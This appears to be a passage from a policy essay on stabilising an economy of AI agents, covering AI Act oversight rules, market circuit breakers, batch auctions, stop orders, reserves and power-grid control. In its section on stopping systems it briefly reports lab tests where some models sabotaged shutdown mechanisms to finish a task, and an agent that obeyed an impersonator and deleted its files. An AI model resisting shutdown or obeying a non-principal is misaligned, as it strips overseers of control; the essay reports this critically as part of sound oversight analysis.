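When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible because crews of two in the flight simulator did no better than individuals, but it would not help if both people simply accepted the computer's answer.

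Article 14 covers understanding and the authority to refuse fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't forbid employers to penalise refusals. The clerk's employer could give her training, a clear manual and a stop button and still send her 400 requests a day. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers of AI systems and the companies that use them. Providers have to make it possible for the clerk to be aware of the bias, but her employer decides her workload. The flight-simulator studies suggest that awareness would help her resist some wrong recommendations but do little to help her catch errors that no system points out.

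The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

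Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while the wholesaler's purchasing agents probably would not. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use, and a general-purpose agent can switch from ordering boxes to ranking job applicants within an afternoon.

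## Automatic halts, compulsory delays and stop orders

If people can't keep up with AI agents, they can slow them down or stop them. A *halt* pauses activity for a while. A *compulsory delay* makes every step take longer, and a *rate limit* caps how many steps agents may take in a given time. A *stop order* lets an authorised person stop the activity until somebody allows it to restart.

In the example of the wholesaler, purchasing agents copy one another's bids, so a pricing error doubles every ten minutes. If a rule makes each round of bidding take six times as long, the error doubles every hour, and the longest response lag at which proportional correction can work rises from 14.4 minutes to about 87 minutes. The rule must not slow the manager's corrections, because she would gain nothing if those also took six times as long.

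A rate limit caps the damage from an unnoticed error, as a daily spending limit would. A halt stops the error from growing for as long as the halt lasts, but agents that restart with the same data and instructions will probably repeat the mistake.

### How the US stock market halts itself

The best-tested halt is the circuit breaker that covers the whole US stock market. Exchanges introduced it in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. They redesigned it after the 2010 Flash Crash did not trigger it. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the rules the exchanges adopted in 2012.

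| Part | What it settles | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the system watches | The S&P 500 index, recalculated every second and compared with the previous day's close |
| Threshold | How bad things must get | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% |
| Trigger | What starts the halt | Software sends the exchanges a message, and no person has to approve it |
| Scope | What stops | All US trading in shares and share options |
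| Duration | How long it lasts | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later; the rest of the day at 20% |
| Restart | How activity resumes | Each share's main exchange collects orders and holds an auction |

Exchanges have found the threshold the hardest part of a circuit breaker to get right. The first version halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points, and in 1988 the 250-point threshold was 12% of the index. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The breaker halted trading for the first time that month. Prices fell further after the 30-minute halt, and a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified halting. As the number of AI agents grows, a cap on their transactions could become outdated in the same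 way.

The 2012 version operated four times in ten days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Each time the index had fallen 7%.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted trading on time, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices became less volatile soon after trading reopened. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. But its members came from the exchanges that run the breaker and from large trading and investment firms, and prices might have settled without the halts.

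*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed trading records and found that halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after reopening. But they also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. On this evidence, the halts helped mainly by giving buyers time to return.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

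A halt could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. If investors expect trading to stop soon, they may sell while they still can. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

Suppose selling in a hurry costs an investor 0.5% of her shares' value, and a trading halt that made her wait until tomorrow would cost her 3%. She should hurry if the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost her 0.6%, she should hurry only if the chance exceeds five in six. Each hurried sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives other investors more reason to hurry, as in a bank run.

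China's experience in January 2016 is the usual evidence for the effect. After a crash the previous summer, regulators introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. on the breaker's first day. It hit the second less than seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later, the market closed after little more than 14 minutes of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016).

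China's regulators suspended the stock market circuit breaker after four trading days. Their spokesman said it was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought its thresholds were too low and too close together.

Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of contracts based on the index. As the index approached a threshold that would trigger the circuit breaker, sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of waiting orders didn't grow to match. In a comparison period without the breaker, distance from the same levels made no difference. They found no magnet effect in ordinary volatility or in the general direction of prices.

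Four days is a short test, and investors had another reason to sell that week. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). The expected sales could explain much of the fall, but they don't obviously explain why jumps became more likely near the thresholds.

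The US halts of 2020 are evidence against the effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching the threshold. On each of the four halt days it fell further after trading reopened, but never by as much as 13%.

Traders had more to lose from a second halt in China than in the US. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. In the US, the second threshold was six points beyond the first and would have halted trading for another 15 minutes. The US circuit breaker of 1997 was more like China's, and Jian and colleagues cite a study that found signs of a rush then too. These three episodes suggest, but don't prove, that a short halt with widely spaced thresholds causes less of a rush.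 The US market has never reached the 20% threshold, which would close it for the day, so nobody knows how traders would behave near it.

### Batch auctions

A circuit breaker halts trading only when there is trouble, while a *batch auction* slows trading all the time, by an amount no person would notice, to remove the reward for being first.

Most exchanges match orders one by one as they arrive. When the price of the E-mini contract moves in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly at the wrong price, and the first trader to buy or sell at that price makes a profit. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed how traders had raced for these profits. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut three thousandths of a second from the round trip between the two cities. Between 2005 and 2011 the time a typical opportunity lasted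 fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Under continuous trading, a trader who is a thousandth of a second faster than her rival wins every race to trade on news. With auctions every tenth of a second, both usually reach the same auction and have to compete on price. Her speed helps only when news arrives so late that she can meet the deadline and her rival can't, which happens 1% of the time.

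The auction has this effect because it treats all orders in the same interval as simultaneous. Holding every order for a tenth of a second would not work, because the fastest trader would still be first. Batch auctions are practical, since Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

The same design could suit AI agents. When a hotel sells its last room to the first agent that asks, every traveller wants a faster agent. If the hotel instead collected offers for a minute and took the best one, an agent could spend ten seconds on a safety check with almost no disadvantage to the traveller. Firms resist delays partly because a firm that slows down alone loses business, and this design removes that reason. It doesn't protect against shared errors, because agents that all rely on the same false report will make the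 same mistake in the same auction.

### A vote that took effect at once

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes to its software and on the use of its funds. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took control of a vote and stole about $77 million, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms. The total damage was $181 million, according to rekt.news' *Beanstalk*.

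The attacker used a *flash loan*, which software grants on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the attacker borrowed $1 billion and briefly held 80% of the voting power, when about two thirds was enough to pass an emergency proposal. The proposal passed, the money moved and the attacker repaid the loan, all before anyone else could respond.

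Beanstalk's waiting period was in the wrong place. An emergency proposal had to wait 24 hours before it could pass, but newly acquired votes counted immediately and the result took effect at once.

A delay between acquiring votes and using them would have made the flash loan useless, because the borrower can't keep the money for even a minute. A delay between the vote and its effect would have left the borrowed votes valid but given honest users time to see the result and, if the rules allowed, cancel it or withdraw their money. Beanstalk's developers shut off voting and paused the project only after the money was gone.

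A waiting period helps only if somebody checks what is pending. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations of this kind, describes a theft from one called Synthetify in October 2023. Its members had seven days to vote on each proposal. The attacker submitted more than 20 over two months, nobody else voted on any of them, and one gave the attacker the organisation's funds. Across the organisations the survey examined, holders of 5% of the tokens voted on average.

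Watching may not be enough either. Members of another project, Tornado Cash, approved a proposal in May 2023 that closely resembled an earlier one but contained a harmful feature they had missed. A longer delay would have helped only if someone had used it to read the code more carefully.

### Proposals for AI agents

A circuit breaker for AI agents would often have no price to track, so it would need other measures. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests monitoring for sudden increases in transactions between agents, groups of agents taking over a shared resource, and the rapid creation of new tools. The market would respond in tiers, ranging from charging particular agents more or limiting their rate to pausing all non-essential agent activity.

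Under this proposal, full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. US share trading restarts after 15 minutes whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Waiting for an explanation is safer if the cause is still present, but finding one could take months, as it did after the Flash Crash. Restarting at a reduced rate during the investigation would be a reasonable compromise.

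*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. In its example, an insurer cuts its price slightly and huge numbers of shopping agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer. Reid and colleagues expect a delay to dampen this cycle and give people time to respond.

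A delay could also make the cycle worse. Suppose 10,000 agents notice the low price at nine o'clock. If they can switch immediately, the insurer might raise its price after the first 2,000, and the rest would stay where they are. If every switch takes effect a day later and the insurer reacts only to customers who have arrived, all 10,000 may have committed to switching before the price changes. So the insurer needs to see pending switches, and the agents need to be able to cancel them.

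Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before transactions become final. They describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 and later lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company catch the error before the seller ships anything.

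One proposal for shared resources, such as computing capacity or water in a reservoir, is to use circuit breakers with secret thresholds, so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know. But agents that repeatedly set off the breaker could estimate the threshold, and honest firms would find it harder to plan.

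Online services already limit how many requests a customer's software can send, and exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, but neither paper reports a trial of its wider scheme on a working economy of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues also assume a controlled market, separate from the open internet, whose operator can monitor and halt every agent. Many of today's agents work on the open internet, which has no such operator.

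### Who may order a stop

In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. People walked past for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the stop button beside him until a transit employee arrived. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody stopped it in about two minutes.

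In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses this case to argue that a stop depends on institutions as well as a button. The law has to settle what a stop can interrupt, who may order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those apply to an AI system while it is running. One of the three, the EU's AI Act, requires a stop button but gives no public authority the power to press it.

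Governments can still use other laws to stop an AI service. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including organisations that used one of them to defend computer networks. Full service returned on 1 July. The episode shows that a government can stop a leading AI service quickly, but that an order can also cut off many people it doesn't cover. Anthropic disputed the evidence for the order and called for a transparent legal process. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down AI systems, but it had not become law by early October.

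Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these cases. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing. The legal figure depends partly on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among systems that act with little supervision, however, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only five. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so the finding is weak evidence about agents that trade or write code.

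Telling an agent to stop may not work. Perez cites laboratory tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and only two of the 1,213 real incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger changed his display name to match its owner's. A stop is more dependable if it works from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its login credentials, and if the system checks who is giving the order.

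### When a halt does harm

False alarms from a circuit breaker could be disruptive. Suppose a breaker checks a payment network every minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It would wrongly halt the network about 53 times a year, and if each halt lasted 15 minutes, the network would lose about 13 hours of payments. If a real fault occurs once a year, the breaker is worth having only if it prevents more damage than those 13 hours cause. Requiring two bad readings in a row would almost eliminate random false alarms, but it would delay each halt by a minute. It wouldn't prevent false alarms from a broken sensor that kept sending the same wrong reading.

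Abrupt stops can also be dangerous. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order because it holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion they wanted to prevent. An agent that stops halfway through a job may have paid a supplier without arranging delivery, or have passed work to other agents that carry on without it. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track delegated work so that a stop reaches all of it. Their pause would exempt essential activity, but somebody would have to decide in advance what is essential, and every firm would have a reason to claim the exemption.

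Activity can also continue where a halt doesn't reach. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange was not connected to the stock market's automatic signal. Its staff halted trading by hand during a conference call, about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps. The lapse was minor, and the organisations involved had prepared for such an event together. Companies whose agents deal with one another across the internet seldom make such joint preparations.

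The right length for a delay depends on who is supposed to use it. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave trading programs time to return, but it was too short for any person to work out what was happening. A fifteen-minute pause gives a trader time to call a client. Even a 24-hour wait for objections would not have stopped the first steps of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI received no security alert for eight days.

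## Spare time, reserves and diversity as protection

Slack can work before anyone notices trouble, whereas a halt works only after a person or a program has noticed it. A shop with ten days' stock can lose its supplier for a week and still serve every customer, even if the manager is away. Because the shop doesn't have to react, it doesn't pass the problem on by buying up its neighbours' supplies.

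### Slack and tight coupling

Richard Cyert and James March brought the idea of organisational slack into the study of organisations in 1963. They defined it, in a passage Suzuki quotes, as the difference between what an organisation has and what it must pay out to keep its members. A firm that pays a little more than it has to in good years can cut the extra in bad years and keep operating. Friedberg adds, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, that much of this slack is hidden because it gives employees some freedom from their managers. But a firm that can get through trouble without changing may put off changes it needs.

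The sociologist Charles Perrow connected slack to disasters after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that four failures there interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, and more than half the reactor core melted. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. A university is complex too, but a mistake there seldom spreads, because another lecturer can take a class and a dean can reverse a decision.

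In Perrow's scheme, a tightly coupled system has only the buffers that its designers built in, while a loosely coupled one also has buffers that nobody planned. For example, a lecturer can often fill in for a colleague, even though she wasn't hired as a spare. Offices staffed by people have many such accidental reserves, and a firm that replaces its clerks with AI agents could lose them without noticing, because they don't appear in any budget.

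A rival group, the high-reliability theorists, pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are dangerous but have few accidents. They attributed this to training, learning from near misses, backup channels and giving front-line staff the authority to act (*High reliability organizations* (2019) gives a fuller list). Scott Sagan then examined accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's theory explained them better. He also argued that backups can do more harm than good.

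Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think both sides misjudged their examples. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers can usually delay or divert planes. Perrow classed nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. He also admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from their accident records.

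Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too, and having a spare had made managers more confident about launching in cold weather. But Leveson and colleagues regard coupling as a design choice, which is their most useful conclusion for an economy of AI agents. Its designers could make the parts less dependent on one another if they accepted some loss of efficiency.

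### A bank with a thin cushion

A bank's equity is what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Suppose a rule limits a bank's assets to 25 times its equity.

| | Thin cushion | Thick cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and equity at the start | 100 and 4 | 100 and 10 |
| After a loss of 1 | 99 and 3 | 99 and 9 |
| Assets the rule now allows | 75 | 225 |
| Forced sales | 24 | None |

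The thinly cushioned bank has to sell 24 times what it lost, and its sales pass the shock on by lowering prices. Suppose ten other banks own only the same bonds and have the same thin cushion, and selling 24 lowers the bonds' price by 0.5%. Each of the ten loses 0.5 and must sell 12, so together they sell 120, five times the original sale. If prices keep falling in proportion, the bonds lose another 2.5%, which wipes out more than half of each bank's remaining equity. Banks with equity of 10 would each lose 0.5 and sell nothing. In the cascade formula, n is 5 at this step for the thinly cushioned banks and zero for the banks with equity of 10.

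Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, model forced sales of assets across a whole banking system. In their model, a bank does the most damage to others when it is large, has a lot of debt relative to its equity, and holds assets that are hard to sell and that other banks also own. A small bank deep in debt can be fragile without endangering others. They applied the model to Europe's debt crisis of 2010–11 and found that modest injections of equity into the most dangerous banks could cut the system's exposure to forced sales by more than half, but that merging the most exposed banks would have done little.

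In the model, letting banks sell gradually did not change total sales or losses. Slower selling could still help in real markets by giving new buyers time to arrive, as the pause in the Flash Crash may have done, but the model does not include this effect.

A cushion absorbs a shock only if its owner is willing to let it shrink. The paper assumes that after a loss, a bank returns to its usual ratio of debt to equity. The bank with equity of 10 would then sell assets worth 9, even though the rule doesn't require it to sell any.

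### What bank reserves have done since 2008

After the 2008 crisis, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more equity and more assets they could sell quickly. The Basel Committee (2021), which wrote the rules, concluded that banks would have come under greater stress in the COVID-19 pandemic without them. In *Basel III Reform Gets a Tick…From the Basel Committee*, Lambert (2022) called a later favourable verdict from the committee perhaps unsurprising. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, concedes in *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* that the rules' effect is hard to separate from that of huge government support.

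The same evaluation refers to banks' reluctance to use their reserves of easily sold assets, though it found only limited evidence that this affected lending. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrates the problem with a story. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds a single taxi, but the driver can't take him because a local rule requires one taxi to be waiting there at all times.

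Past bank runs provide some independent evidence for holding larger reserves. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that researchers at the New York Fed studied more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted a bank's failure better than panic did. But most depositors in the past had to queue, so a strong bank had time to raise cash. It might have much less time if AI agents could withdraw the same money in minutes.

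Reserves also tend to be designed for the last crisis. Liberty Street Economics' *Banking System Vulnerability* (2025) estimates how much extra equity US banks would need to keep their equity at 10% of risk-weighted assets after a severe shock. The shortfall would be only $1.9 billion in a repeat of 2008, but $161 billion in a repeat of the 2022 rise in interest rates, counting every loss on the banks' bonds. US banks passed the Federal Reserve's stress tests again in June 2026, which led Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, to ask whether the tests are severe enough.

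### Stocks of goods in a long shortage

Many manufacturers entered the pandemic with very small stocks because they used just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them. Toyota, which made the method famous, had made an exception for computer chips after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and had its suppliers keep as much as six months' worth. In early 2021 it kept its factories running while competitors stopped production for lack of chips. But the shortage lasted, and that September Toyota cut its planned worldwide output by 40%.

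Firms that stockpile during a shortage can make it worse. In 2021 many chip buyers ordered more than they needed, so manufacturers couldn't tell real demand from hoarding. Stocks can also expire. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Ontario stored about 55 million protective masks, which had expired by the time COVID-19 arrived.

The most recent large test of reserves as protection involves oil. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) credits withdrawals from petroleum reserves with keeping energy markets steadier during this year's supply disruptions, but warns that this protection is fading.

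### Reserves in an economy of AI agents

Each kind of slack covers some failures of AI agents and leaves others untouched.

| Slack | What it absorbs | What it doesn't absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | One agent's runaway purchases | Harm that costs nothing, or many agents making the same mistake within their limits |
| Stocks of goods | An interruption shorter than the stock lasts | A longer one, or false records of what is in stock |
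| Manual fallbacks, such as paper forms and hand controls | An outage that stops every agent | The full normal volume of work |
| People who keep the skill to take over | A situation that the agents misjudge | An error that does its damage before anyone can step in |
| Different models for the same task | A fault in one model | A false report that misleads every model |

A spending limit protects the firm that sets it much better than it protects the market. If 10,000 firms each let an agent spend $10,000 a day, and all the agents predict a shortage of the same component, they can spend $100 million on it in one day without any of them exceeding its limit.

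When agents fail, the people who take over can usually do only part of the agents' work. The wholesaler's one buyer could handle at most 48 of the 2,000 contracts the agents usually handle each day, so the firm would need to decide before a failure which orders matter most.

### Whether people keep the skill to take over

In March 2019 hackers locked thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Its staff switched to pen and paper, and the BBC reported that in some plants retired workers came back to help run machines the old way. Elsewhere, production lines had to stop. The company was lucky that people who remembered the old methods were still available. Twenty years after a firm hands a job to AI agents, there may be nobody left who knows how to do it.

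Skill can fade much faster than that. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors weren't assigned to use AI at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. But the study measured performance on the job, so it is better evidence than the brain recordings of essay writers that Mitchell and colleagues cited.

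In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even though they seldom flew by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out which instrument had failed. For people who supervise AI agents, regular practice at diagnosing faults may therefore matter more than practice at routine tasks.

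Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This fits the "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues describe, but a quiz taken right after one task can't show how good the programmers would be after several years.

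### How much different models help

Suppose two models each fail at a task 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 tasks, so adding the second model divides the risk by 100. If half of each model's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same error in their training data, both fail about once in 200 tasks, so the second model only halves the risk.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. AI models seem to have the same weakness. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong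 answer 60% of the time. Like Ross and colleagues, they found that better models made more similar errors.

A mix of people and models may be more diverse than a mix of models. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that people in a group bring different knowledge, experience and personalities, and that the resulting friction helps them notice problems and change course. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, and people in groups can also make the same errors.

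Diversity is most valuable when each model can do the job alone and the firm can switch between them quickly. If every payment has to pass through three different models in turn, a failure in any one of them stops it, so the firm has more ways to fail than with a single model.

### The cost of slack

Critics object that reserves are expensive and mostly sit idle. In *Slack resources, firm performance, and the institutional context*, Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert tested this objection on 162,633 private firms in 26 European countries. Spare money improved performance, though each extra amount helped less, while spare staff lowered it. The results therefore support the critics on spare staff, and a firm under pressure will probably cut the employees who could take over from its AI agents before it cuts its cash.

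However, a firm's performance doesn't include the harm its failures do to other people. A trained standby team may cost a firm more than it saves the firm, even if it is worth the money once customers' losses are counted. Firms skip human checks for the same reason, and liability or a rule that applies to every competitor could help here too.

### Whether faster agents would use it up

A reserve runs out sooner when agents act faster. If a faulty agent wastes $100 on each purchase, a reserve of $100,000 lasts 100 days at ten purchases a day and one hour at 1,000 purchases an hour. A firm can set its reserve to cover a certain number of hours of activity instead of fixing a dollar amount, or it can cap how fast the agents may buy.

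Growing errors are harder to absorb. If the total loss doubles every ten minutes, a reserve twice as large lasts only ten minutes longer. Any practical reserve will soon run out, so it has to be combined with something that stops the growth.

Agents may also use up slack in calm times. A purchasing agent told to cut costs will treat ten days' stock as waste, and its owner may agree after a few years without a shortage. The agents should therefore not be able to reduce the reserve, and someone who doesn't profit from the savings should decide when the firm may draw on it. Even then, people may take bigger risks because the reserve exists, as managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* did because its booster joints had a second seal.

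### Friction that protects incumbents

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, see ordinary delay and bureaucracy as a form of slack. They argue that societies have survived deep conflicts over values partly because slow, loosely connected institutions kept many failures local. In their view, very capable AI would remove this margin of error by speeding up decisions and tying systems together. However, they do not measure which frictions protected societies.

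A lot of friction mainly protects incumbents. Many US states require a hospital to prove need before it expands, and existing hospitals can object. A gym that accepts cancellations only by post profits from every customer who gives up trying to cancel. If AI agents make such obstacles useless, the public loses nothing. Friction also burdens some people more than others. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), which favours deliberate friction in AI tools, warns that too much would hurt people with cognitive decline or poor digital skills.

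The same obstacle can protect an institution and shut out people it should help. Suppose a benefits office makes a million decisions a year, and only 1% of people appeal because the form takes a day to fill in. The office has enough staff for those 10,000 appeals. If AI agents start completing the form for anyone with a plausible case, the office might receive 200,000 appeals, and urgent ones would wait for years. The long form had kept the office stable partly by making people with good cases give up. Keeping agents out would restore that stability, but those people would give up again. Hiring more staff and correcting the decisions that most often lead to appeals would protect the office without shutting them out.

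## Automatic safeguards under human authority

A reserve only delays failure, so something has to correct the error before the reserve runs out. The strongest reply to the instability argument is that machines could make the correction if people are too slow. Societies already depend on systems that no person could control by hand, and keep those systems stable by letting machines make fast corrections within limits that people set more slowly.

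The mathematics of delay supports part of this reply. When an error is growing, the system's stability depends on the growth rate multiplied by the response lag. If AI makes errors grow ten times as fast but corrections arrive in a tenth of the time, the product stays the same and the system is as stable as before.

When errors grow faster, any step in the response that doesn't speed up can make the correction too late. Suppose a pricing error doubles every ten minutes, monitors take five minutes to notice it, and a manager takes five more to respond. Together they take ten minutes, which is within the 14.4-minute limit. If the error doubles every minute instead, the limit falls to about 86 seconds. Monitors ten times as fast would notice the error in 30 seconds, but the manager would still need five minutes. The correction would have to be automatic, and the manager would decide in advance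 what it may do.

### How a power grid corrects itself

Continental Europe's power grid works this way. Its alternating current should complete 50 cycles a second. This frequency falls when people use more electricity than power stations generate, and rises when they use less. It is nearly the same across the grid, so a power station can detect a shortage in another country without waiting for a message.

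Three layers of reserves then respond, according to *Balancing*, a guide by the Austrian grid operator APG, and *Balancing services*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

| Layer | What activates it | Fully available within | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Automatic response across the continent | 30 seconds | Stops the frequency from moving further |
| Second | Automatic control in the area where the problem arose | 5 minutes | Brings the frequency back to 50 |
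| Third | Operators | 15 minutes | Takes over from the second layer |

Suppose a power station producing 1,500 megawatts (MW) fails. The first layer has about 3,000 MW in reserve and releases it in proportion to the fall in frequency, reaching the full amount at 49.8 cycles per second. The frequency therefore settles at roughly 49.9, with half the reserve in use. This layer can't restore the frequency fully by itself, because its reserve would switch off as the frequency rose. The slower second layer removes the remaining deviation, as *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) explains. As the second layer's 1,500 MW arrive, the first layer returns to standby.

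Without this handover, a grid that had covered one failure would be vulnerable to the next. If a second station producing 2,000 MW failed in the first minute, the total shortage would be 3,500 MW, more than the 3,000 MW the first layer holds. If it failed a quarter of an hour later, the handover would have made all 3,000 MW available again.

Engineers keep the second layer slow on purpose because their models of the first layer are uncertain and measurements take time to collect and send, according to *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control* (2020). If the second layer were as fast as the first, it would respond to a shortage that the first was already covering, and together they would overcorrect. *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) attributes the success of many versions of this design to the gap between the first layer's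 timescale of seconds and the second's of minutes. It also cites an older judgement that a faster second layer is "neither possible nor desired".

People who oversee automatic safeguards do most of their work before the safeguards act. Grid operators calculate how much reserve they need, buy it at auction and check that suppliers meet the technical requirements. Nobody approves the automatic corrections one by one. Slow human supervision of AI agents is therefore not necessarily a weakness. A manager can revise limits once a week while automatic checks act in seconds, provided she doesn't also try to fix problems the checks are already correcting.

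### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind, because it began with too much voltage rather than too little power.

Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on the lines. Power stations help hold it down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. Protective devices disconnect a station when the voltage gets dangerously high. Each device protects its own station, but a disconnected station no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises for the others.

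| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
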